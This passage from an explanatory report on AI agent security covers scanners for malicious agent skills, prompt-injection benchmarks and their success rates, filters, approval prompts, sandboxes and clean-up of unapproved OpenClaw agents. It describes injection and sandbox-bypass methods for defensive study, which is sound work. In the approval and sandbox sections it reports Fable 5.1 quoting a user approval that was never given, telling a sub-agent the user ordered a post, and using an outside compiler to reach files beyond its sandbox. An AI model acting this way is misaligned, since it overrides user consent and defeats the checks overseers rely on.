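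The strongest scanner found 98.4% of the skills with malicious code, but a far smaller share of those that used prompt injection or tried to control the agent. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.6%. The researchers had a model generate most of the malicious skills, so the results are a better guide to which kinds of attack the scanners miss than to how well they would perform on a real marketplace.

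VirusTotal rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when the researchers counted only real malicious skills. Its recall varied by 66 percentage points depending on which part of the collection they used. One cryptocurrency-theft campaign dominated the real skills, and antivirus engines may simply have been good at recognising it. ClawHub can expect VirusTotal to catch more copies of that campaign, but should be less confident that it will catch a new kind of attack.

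Guo and colleagues also tested scanners made for ordinary packages and defences made for prompt injection. The worst of these wrongly flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills. Even if it had flagged every malicious skill too, fewer than half of its alerts would have been correct.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a detector based on the premise that a planted instruction can work only if the model pays attention to it. A small model reads the whole skill, and the detector measures how much attention each passage receives. It then sends the five passages that received the most attention to a larger model, which judges whether any of them is malicious. Scanning 134,934 skills from three marketplaces this way cost about $34.

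Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills. They agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.83. This excludes 121 skills on which the reviewers disagreed and 80 security tools that either attackers or defenders could use. Counting those 80 as false alarms would lower precision to 0.55. Some of the 359 came from a comparison scan that read each skill in full, but the detector's own results, 109 malicious skills and 23 false alarms, also give 0.83.

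In the laboratory, the detector raised no false alarms but found only 11 of 21 malicious skills. On a sample of the marketplace skills, it found 62 of 65 malicious ones, while the SkillSpector scanner found 13 and Cisco's found 10. This comparison favours the new detector, because the sample consisted of skills that it or the comparison scan had already flagged. The laboratory result is probably a better guide to how many it misses. The two existing scanners raised only one false alarm between them but missed most of the malicious skills in the sample, so a clean result from either is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

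### Why plain instructions are harder to judge than code

A scanner can look for signs of code that collects login keys and sends them to a server, and a sandbox can record the files the code opens and the connections it makes. But whether a written instruction is malicious often depends on what the user wanted and who will receive the result.

Etteib and colleagues found a skill described as preparing projects for release. It gathered the project's configuration files, including passwords and keys, and uploaded them to a location described as the team's shared storage. A legitimate company tool might contain nearly the same instruction. To tell them apart, the scanner would have to identify the storage's owner, which the text did not reliably show.

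Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions in places that should contain only data. This doesn't work for skills, which consist of instructions that users install for the agent to follow. When Etteib and colleagues tried an earlier attention-based detector on skills, it did little better than chance. Their own detector was much better at finding the important passages than at judging them. In the laboratory, it ranked the planted instruction among the top five passages in about 18 of the 21 malicious skills, so the judging model must have read and cleared about seven of those instructions.

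An instruction's effect also varies with the model that reads it. Guo and colleagues ran every candidate skill through an agent to check that it was malicious. They confirmed 94.5% of those with harmful code but only 75.8% of those that relied on prompt injection, even though they counted cases where the agent recognised the attack and refused as confirmations. A skill that has no effect on the agent used in a scanner's test may still influence a different one.

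An attacker can also split an attack between a skill's instructions and its code, so that neither has to look harmful by itself. For example, the instructions might have the agent download an ordinary-looking settings file, which a script in the skill then loads. Guo and colleagues found that package scanners and prompt-injection defences each examined only one half of such a skill, and that combining their results did not reveal the connection between the halves.

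## How well do defences inside the agent hold?

Hostile text that registries and scanners miss still has to get past the agent's own defences. Developers train the model to ignore planted instructions. They also filter what it reads and does, ask a person to approve risky actions, and use ordinary software to limit its access. Training, filters and approval make a successful attack less likely. Access limits enforced outside the model can block an action altogether, but they also block some useful work.

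### Training the model to resist

Developers train a model against prompt injection by giving it practice tasks in which a web page or tool result contains someone else's instruction. They reward the model for finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted instruction. The model gets better at recognising such text, but it still processes instructions and data as one sequence, so training cannot guarantee that it will ignore every planted instruction.

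Developers often publish their test results in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark reuses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, take over a system or send money.

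An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate with fifteen attempts, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The comparison may not be entirely even, because Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

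These rates depend on the attacks as well as the model. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the rate for the same model and number of attempts was 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and the new results also included requests that a safety filter had passed to an older model.

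OpenAI's results show that its models resist direct injections better than indirect ones, which reach an agent through outside content. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

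PromptArmor, a security company, advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. If this is right, the model is very resistant to prompt injection but not immune.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

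| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If training makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Such training may be enough to protect an agent that an attacker can reach only a few times, but it does less to protect an email assistant, because an attacker can easily send the same message to a thousand inboxes.

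If OpenAI's 97.13% is a rate per attempt, an indirect injection succeeds 2.87% of the time. Ten independent attempts would then give an attacker about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent, as a February 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6 shows. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The formula gives a success rate of about 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

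This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's later version of this test has 14 scenarios, and breaking 11 of 14 would give the 78.6% rate. If the earlier version also had 14, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts while others were broken quickly, and the 17.8% average would describe neither group well.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, which raises its chance of success. And when thousands of people use the same model, one successful message may work against many of them at once. But Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and that a real attacker usually knows less about the target than a tester does.

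### Filters on what the agent reads and does

A filter can examine incoming text before the model acts on it, or an action before the harness carries it out. Anthropic uses both kinds. Its probes inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction, and a separate classifier blocks tool requests that seem dangerous. Together they make up "auto mode", now the default in Claude Code.

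Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without these filters. For the coding and desktop tests, Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios. The filtered coding and desktop tests used only the probes, while the filtered browser test used full auto mode.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
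| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Desktop | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes in 110 scenarios |

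In both coding tests, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But by trying repeatedly, the stronger attacker could still break 36 of the 38 scenarios it could break without the probes.

The browser test had a much better result, but its attacks were easier to withstand. The testers had developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them without adapting them to Fable 5.1 or auto mode. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

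Much of Fable 5.1's weakness in the coding tests came from a different safety measure. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, it passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to fool. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. With the stronger attacker, it answered about 64%, and every successful attack went through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

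That impressive record may overstate the newer model's resistance to attacks, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and these may have included the most effective attacks. In any case, users get the whole system, including the older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

In October 2025, *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues) reported that attackers who adapted their methods defeated most of twelve published defences. Results since then have been similar. The stronger Gray Swan attacker succeeded in about 91% of its coding attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking, and 18% with the probes on. infosecge's *Comment and Control* describes how Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University used one family of injections to compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

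Attackers can also avoid wording that sounds like an order. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that the best-defended setup blocked every openly worded attack in a skill. Attacks without an explicit instruction succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time across the setups tested. Resistance to planted instructions would not have helped in the llms.txt study either, because the agents were following legitimate documentation.

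Using two filters helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose one misses 20% of attacks and the other 10%. Together they would miss 2% if their mistakes were unrelated, but as many as 10% if the same well-disguised attacks got past both. Anthropic's two filters should make different mistakes more often because one checks text coming in and the other checks actions going out.

Attacks that unfold slowly are harder to catch and to measure. A filter that checks each session separately can miss a planted note that the agent uses weeks later. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in the survey, which covers research up to April 2026, tested attacks that build up across sessions, so a low score on a test of single tasks is weak evidence about the risk from poisoned memory.

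### Asking a person

A harness can pause before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. This gives the user a chance to notice that the agent is doing something they never asked for. It works only if the user reads the approval request, understands it and has enough information to judge it.

People who see many permission requests tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic said in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are presumably legitimate, but a user who has approved dozens of harmless commands in a row is poorly prepared to spot a harmful one.

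A 2012 study of Android users measured attention more directly. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it, and few understood what the permissions meant. Programmers probably understand their tools better than those phone users did, but they also see far more prompts.

Asking the user for permission less often can make each request more useful. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, because the agent had to ask only when it needed to leave a restricted area. Auto mode goes further by letting a classifier make most of these decisions instead of the user, but the classifier is another model that an attacker might fool.

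The wording of an approval request also matters. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the planted instructions led Codex to leave a harmful change out of its summaries. An approval screen should therefore show the exact command, file or recipient the harness is about to use, instead of relying on the agent's description.

An approval also has to come from a source the agent cannot imitate. In one case Anthropic found while monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model met the requirement by quoting an approval the user had never written. In another, a secondary agent refused to post a code review because it had no direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new secondary agent and told it that the user was giving the order, but auto mode blocked the command.

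Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. No attacker was involved, and the model was generally trying to finish something its user wanted. But an approval that the model can write for itself would protect no better against a hijacked agent. The harness should collect the approval directly from the person and keep it where the model can't access it.

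### Limits outside the model

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so an injected instruction that the model follows does not change them. If the sandbox works correctly and contains no password file, the instruction cannot make the agent read one.

The sandbox guarantees protection only against the actions it blocks. An agent that fixes code must be allowed to change it, so an attacker may still persuade it to make a harmful change. An agent that can read private messages and write to a public website can leak the messages even if it can't reach any other address. Google's issue-sorting bot was allowed to run only a few commands, but they were enough to publish its secret keys.

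Shared services can also create a way around the boundary, as Cline's build cache did. One of Anthropic's partners made a similar mistake in a test of Fable 5.1. The model ran inside a sandbox but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. The partner later found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same.

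Anthropic rated the incident as low severity because the model didn't hide what it was doing or alter anything outside the test. The partner has since fixed the flaw. Anyone who builds a sandbox still has to examine each outside service that acts on the agent's behalf, since that service may have access the agent lacks.

Separating privileges limits the damage further. The owner of a mail account can connect an agent to a small program that holds the password and only saves drafts, instead of giving the agent the password. The agent can then write a bad email but cannot send it. The same approach would let a coding agent propose a release without holding a publishing token.

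These measures take effort to set up, and they get in the way. A developer may have to approve each new website or copy files into the sandbox by hand. Many people never enable the sandbox, and some who do will turn it off. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped hostile text from spreading in the AgentWorm experiments, but it is off by default.

### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Some designs aim to stay safe even when the model fails to notice an attack. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented one such design, CaMeL, in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL prevents the model that plans the work from reading text that might mislead it.

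Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in some meeting notes. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and sends the report. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before sending the report, it checks whether its security policy allows this document to go to an address taken from those notes.

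An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step, such as deleting files, because the planning model never reads the notes. The instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address, and the policy would then have to block the message or ask the user about it. CaMeL therefore protects the sequence of actions more firmly than the information that goes into them, and it depends on someone having written a sensible policy.

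This separation makes the agent somewhat less capable. In the revised paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the standard AgentDojo test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss would probably be greater for work that can't be planned in advance. A coding agent often must read an error message before deciding what to do next, and that message may contain text written by a stranger. Asking the user frequent policy questions would also bring back approval fatigue.

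Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is a simpler guideline that developers can apply without building a new system. It identifies three properties that are dangerous together: handling untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent should have no more than two of these in a session. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it or another reliable check should approve its actions.

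Cline's bot arguably had all three, since it read strangers' bug reports, held an API key and ran commands. Cline could have followed the rule by having the bot suggest replies for a maintainer to post, without letting it run anything. A typical email assistant also has all three. Its owner could restrict it to messages from known contacts or have it write drafts without sending them, but either choice would make it much less convenient.

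An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent that reads hostile text but has no private data could delete files or install unwanted software. Splitting work between sessions can also defeat the rule if the agent carries notes from one to the next, because a stranger's text in the first session may influence an action in the second. Zha and Wang's worm defence addresses this by tracking which files contain untrusted text, though it also restricts what the agent can do.

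### Can better models make the risk tolerable?

Some people expect better models to reduce prompt injection to a rate that users can accept, and progress during 2026 supports them. In the desktop tests, attackers succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts against Opus 4.6 in February, but on only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in September. The tests may have changed in between, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, after Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios with its own software.

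Supporters of this view can also point out that companies already tolerate employees who sometimes fall for fraudulent emails. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI now makes this comparison, treating injection more like social engineering (the manipulation of people) than an input-filtering problem. Using an agent could reduce the overall risk if it is harder to deceive than the person who would otherwise do the work.

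David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued the opposite in December 2025: designers should assume injection will sometimes succeed and limit what it can achieve. OpenAI also acknowledged that month, according to The Decoder, that the problem may never be fully solved. Opus 5's history is a good reason for caution. In July, Anthropic listed resistance to injection among the model's largest safety gains. Less than six weeks later, it published the results in which a stronger attacker broke all 40 coding scenarios, even with the probes on.

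Anthropic calls that test highly permissive, since the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. Most criminals would have a harder time. But the comparison with employees also supports containment, because a well-run company, as well as training its employees, limits what each of them can do and requires a second person to approve large payments.

The failure rate an agent's owner can tolerate depends on the worst thing the agent can do. If an assistant that only writes drafts is fooled once in a thousand attempts, its owner has to delete a strange email. The same rate would be far too high for an agent that anyone can write to and that can publish software to millions of people. There, a hard limit on publishing helps more than another improvement in the model's score on prompt injection tests.

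Containment is also incomplete, because a sandbox can't check whether an invoice is genuine. If the agent's job is to pay invoices, the payment system can cap the amount and restrict who receives money, but within those limits the owner still depends on the model's judgement.

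## How can an organisation find and remove an agent it did not approve?

Cline's bad release left OpenClaw on an unknown number of developers' computers. A company will find these copies harder to identify than ordinary malware, because some of its staff may have installed the same program on purpose.

### Why antivirus software may not raise an alarm

Antivirus software looks for malicious code it recognises and for behaviour typical of malware. OpenClaw's code is the same whoever installed it, and running commands, reading files and sending messages are its normal functions. According to TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*, security software on the computer cannot on its own interpret an agent's behaviour, so companies also need tools that look for unusual activity.

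A security company can still flag the program. Sophos searched its customers' systems for OpenClaw and now detects it as a "potentially unwanted application", according to its article *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*. Security companies use this label for software that isn't malware but that an organisation may not want. The alert shows that OpenClaw is present, but not whether the computer's owner wanted it.

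An organisation has to use its own records to tell whether an agent was approved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. Microsoft advises security staff who find OpenClaw to check whether the computer belongs to an approved trial. If it doesn't, they can look at what started the installation. On a computer affected by the Cline release, they could see from detailed logs that OpenClaw was installed while npm was installing Cline.

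An agent on the approved list still needs checking, because a hijacked agent keeps its place on the list.

### Software inventories and lists of permitted programs

A software inventory records which programs are on each computer. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) describes how the security company's products look for the agent. They list OpenClaw packages on a company's managed computers, detect when a computer looks up the address of OpenClaw's website, and search the internet for OpenClaw services that outsiders can reach.

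These methods find different copies. OpenClaw probably never started on most of the computers affected by the Cline release, so a package list would show those copies, but the other two methods would probably miss them. An employee's personal laptop would not appear in the package list, though its web lookups might be visible while it is on the office network.

Microsoft published its own searches on 19 February 2026, two days after the Cline release. The main one checks 30 days of records for programs and commands that contain any of three names OpenClaw has used. It could have found the Cline installations, because the install script's command included the word "openclaw". But if a copy never ran, the search would have missed it once the install command was more than 30 days old. The search also wouldn't find a different agent, such as the Hermes Agent that the Carbonato botnet installs,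 unless someone added its name.

Microsoft also offers a search for skills that appear on only a few of a company's computers. This could help staff notice a malicious skill with a name similar to an approved skill's. Neither Microsoft nor CrowdStrike reports how many installations its methods find or miss.

A list of permitted programs goes further than an inventory because it stops anything else from running. Microsoft mentions this only briefly, advising companies to restrict where software can be installed from and whose software is allowed "where feasible". Such a list would work well on an accountant's computer, which needs a small and stable set of programs. It is harder to use on a developer's computer, because OpenClaw runs on Node.js, which many developers need. A rule that permits Node.js may also permit OpenClaw unless it checks which code Node.js is running.

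Such a list cannot stop an attacker from hijacking an approved agent. It also doesn't cover a skill that consists only of written instructions, because the skill is not a program.

Both inventories and lists of permitted programs still work when the model runs locally, because the harness has to be on the computer either way. A local model may make the agent easier to find, since it adds many gigabytes of weights and the software to run them.

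### New background services and changed settings

An agent that must keep running after a restart needs something to relaunch it, usually a background service or a scheduled task. Security staff can set an alert for new services and tasks. Such an alert would find an OpenClaw Gateway set up to run permanently, whether its model was local or hosted. It would have missed the copies of OpenClaw from the Cline release, which did not run as a service.

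Microsoft's searches also find agents that accept network connections or start command-line and download tools. Coding agents normally do these things, so many results will be harmless. Microsoft suggests starting with cases where the agent's tools access stored passwords, install new packages or contact unusual addresses.

Monitoring an agent's settings can help reveal that someone has hijacked it. Microsoft advises owners to review the agent's saved instructions regularly for unexpected permanent rules and newly trusted sources. A company could also keep a copy of the approved settings and compare it with the current ones. The comparison should work better for a file that rarely changes, such as the one that describes OpenClaw's character and limits, than for the agent's memory.

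There is little evidence that these checks work. In February 2026 MITRE listed defences against poisoned memory, including keeping logs and separating the agent's components, but did not report how well they perform. For attacks that change an agent's configuration to disable its security features, MITRE listed defences as "Still Under Investigation".

### Network rules and the location of the model

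Companies can use network rules to block model providers they don't use, or to let only approved computers contact the ones they do use. Whether these rules can detect an agent depends mainly on where its model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the network shows | Who can cut off the model |
|---|---|---|
| A provider, using the owner's key | Traffic that may look like the owner's normal use | The owner, the provider or the network administrator |
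| A provider, using the attacker's key | Traffic to a provider that the organisation may not use | The provider or the network administrator |
| The attacker's own server | Traffic to an unfamiliar address | The network administrator |
| The same computer | No traffic to a model | Whoever controls the computer |

A rule that blocks known model providers has no effect in the last two cases. Microsoft recommends a stricter rule, under which computers that run agents can connect only to the destinations their work requires. This would also block connections to an attacker's server and could stop an agent with a local model from receiving orders through a chat service. But someone has to maintain the list of destinations, and a developer who needs to visit a new website every day may soon ask for an exception.

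Companies can also look at which program is making the connection. Microsoft's *SesameOp*, described below, includes a search that counts the programs contacting OpenAI and the computers each one runs on. This can reveal an unexpected program, such as a spreadsheet, even on a network where AI traffic is normal.

### Separate identities for agents

An agent that uses an employee's account leaves records that look like the employee's activity. To avoid this, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, with access only to what its task requires. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The company can then see what each agent did and shut one down without locking out an employee.

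Separate identities are less useful for finding an unapproved agent. An agent from a bad update won't be registered, so it can't use a service that accepts only registered agents. But it may be able to use the employee's saved passwords and open login sessions, and its activity would then look like the employee's. An attacker who steals an approved agent's keys can similarly pass as that agent, and the agencies caution that software trained to recognise normal behaviour may not detect the impersonation.

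An organisation can also check the permissions granted to outside apps. An employee can let an agent read a company mailbox by approving the connection on a consent screen, without sharing a password. Microsoft advises companies to search for apps with extensive permissions and check whether anyone still needs them. The cloud service stores the record of these permissions, so the search works wherever the agent and its model run.

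Microsoft has also announced on its Windows blog that companies will be able to use its management tools to apply sandbox restrictions to individual agents. This will help most with agents a company already knows about.

### What model providers can do

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a case where a model provider disabled a key and an account linked to an attack, although the malware was not an AI agent. Microsoft's investigators found the malware, a backdoor they called SesameOp, in July 2025 while responding to a break-in. The intruders had been in the victim's network for several months, apparently to spy on it.

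SesameOp collected encrypted commands from an OpenAI account, ran them on the victim's computer and posted the results back to the account. The traffic went to a well-known company, so it attracted less suspicion than a connection to an unknown server. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled a key and an account that the intruders had probably used.

OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited use of its service, so a provider looking for harmful prompts would have had little to notice. People investigating the victim's computers found the malware instead. Disabling the key stopped the malware from exchanging messages through the account but could not remove it from the victim's network. Microsoft does not report how quickly OpenAI acted or whether the intruders came back by another route.

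Google's action against PROMPTSPY, the Android backdoor that used Gemini, had a similar limit because the malware's developers could send infected phones a new key. The decision is harder for a provider when an agent uses the owner's key, because closing the account would also stop the owner's legitimate tools, and the provider may not be able to tell their requests from the agent's. The owner can revoke the key, but should wait until the agent is gone before putting a new one on the computer, because the agent may be able to use that one too.

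These cases show that providers can interrupt an attack, but there is little public evidence on how long the interruption lasts. A provider also cannot control an open-weight model running on the victim's computer or the attacker's server.

### Why updating Cline left OpenClaw in place

The altered Cline package had npm install OpenClaw as a separate program. When a user later updated Cline, npm replaced Cline's files but left OpenClaw in place. Uninstalling Cline would not have removed OpenClaw either.

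A company that checked only whether its developers had the clean version from Cline would therefore have declared the problem solved too early.

### A clean-up sequence

The steps below combine advice from Microsoft, CrowdStrike, OpenClaw and Cline with lessons from the attacks described earlier. They assume the agent may have run. An organisation can skip some of them if its logs indicate that the agent never started.

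1. Disconnect the computer from the network. This cuts the agent off from a hosted model and from new instructions. An agent with a local model can keep working offline, so someone may have to stop it immediately. Disconnecting the computer also does nothing about passwords the attacker has already copied. Staff should revoke the most powerful credentials early, after checking for malware that reacts to revocation, such as the tensorlake worm.

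2. Save the records before deleting anything. These include the agent's settings, saved instructions, memory and conversation records, along with the computer's logs. Microsoft notes that a copy of OpenClaw's whole data folder also contains its passwords and keys, so investigators need to store it securely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping agents from writing to logs, since otherwise a hijacked agent could alter the evidence.

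3. Stop the background service, then remove the agent. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* gives this order because the service can keep running after the main program has gone. The standard removal prompt preselects only the service. The user has to select the agent's data, its workspace and the Mac app separately, and may still need to remove the command-line program. A second copy of OpenClaw may also remain, or a service under one of its earlier names.

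4. Check the agent's add-ons and anything else that could bring it back. In OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*, the first threat listed is a malicious skill. Staff should also look for scheduled tasks, new chat connections, remote-control programs and changes to the settings of other coding agents. They need to check every user account on the computer, as well as permissions in cloud services, which remain even if someone erases the whole disk.

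5. Replace the credentials the agent could have reached, working from a clean computer. The list may include keys to model providers, publishing tokens, cloud accounts and open browser sessions. It should be based on what the agent could access, because the logs may not show everything it read.

6. Confirm that each old credential no longer works. Because a management page can omit a token, as it did at Cline, staff should test the credential itself or match its fingerprint, a short code that identifies a particular key.

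CrowdStrike sells a tool that automates part of this work. It looks for OpenClaw in common locations on Windows, Mac and Linux computers, then deletes the program and its services, scheduled tasks and configuration folders. This is much faster than cleaning hundreds of computers by hand, but a company should save the records before running the tool because it deletes some of them. CrowdStrike's description of the tool does not include replacing credentials. A "not-found" result means only that the tool found nothing in the places it checked.

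If the agent ran with unknown instructions, rebuilding the computer is safer than trying to find every change. Microsoft recommends rebuilding immediately after any suspicious behaviour, because an attacker may have left only a small change to the configuration. The agent's old memory and instructions could contain the text that caused the trouble, so someone has to review them before the new installation reuses them, or start with a backup from before the attack.

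None of the four organisations has published a test of how often its clean-up advice leaves something behind.

### Official guidance

Most official material on unapproved agents is advice. MITRE's recommendations date from 9 February 2026 and Microsoft's from 19 February, when OpenClaw was only a few months old. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance with its Australian partner and four other agencies on 1 May. That guidance mainly covers agents an organisation chooses to use, so its registry and identity rules help with unapproved agents only indirectly.

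The agencies say that security tools for agents have gaps, that standards are immature, and that weaknesses in current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

NIST's guidance is less complete. TechTarget reports that the agency is developing versions of its widely used catalogue of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. Until those are ready, companies can use the existing catalogue, which covers access, record-keeping and supply chains.

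Organisations also need to take care when removing approved agents they no longer need. According to the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, agents that are not shut down securely can keep their access and continue to act. A year later, a forgotten agent may be as hard to explain as one that arrived in a bad update.

### When a software maker has to report an attack

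The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a legal duty on the companies that make software and connected devices rather than the organisations that use them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses in their products that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect the products' security.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires the manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident or an exploited weakness, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. For an exploited weakness, it is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

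The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the event and, where necessary, what they can do to limit the harm. After a release like Cline's, this should include telling them to remove the extra program. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the national team may do so. The law sets no deadline in hours for informing users, although they may need to know more urgently than the authorities do.

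The February attack happened before these duties began. A similar attack today on a product sold or supplied commercially in the EU would probably count as a severe incident, though the wording leaves some room for argument. An incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. A company might argue that nobody received malicious code, as Cline said in its post-mortem. But an incident also counts as severe if it could weaken the product's ability to protect important data or functions. An attack that lets an intruder publish releases in the company's name seems to meet that test.

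The law is less clear about when a manufacturer would have to report prompt injection. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which could include an agent's tendency to follow planted text. But the duty to report applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on their own computer would not be enough.

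ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, says the duty will extend to "open-source software stewards" on 11 December 2027. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that support open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. The foundation that looks after OpenClaw may be one. A company that makes open-source software as part of its business can already count as a manufacturer, even if it gives the software away.

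An organisation that finds an unapproved agent on its own computers does not have to report it under these rules, although other laws may require a report if the agent exposed personal data. The Act also lets anyone report an incident voluntarily, but ENISA plans to add this option to its reporting platform later.

The 24-hour reporting deadline would have done little to stop the bad Cline release from spreading, because it was the current version for only about eight hours. An early report would help more with the clean-up, because other organisations would know to look for a program that the next update won't remove.
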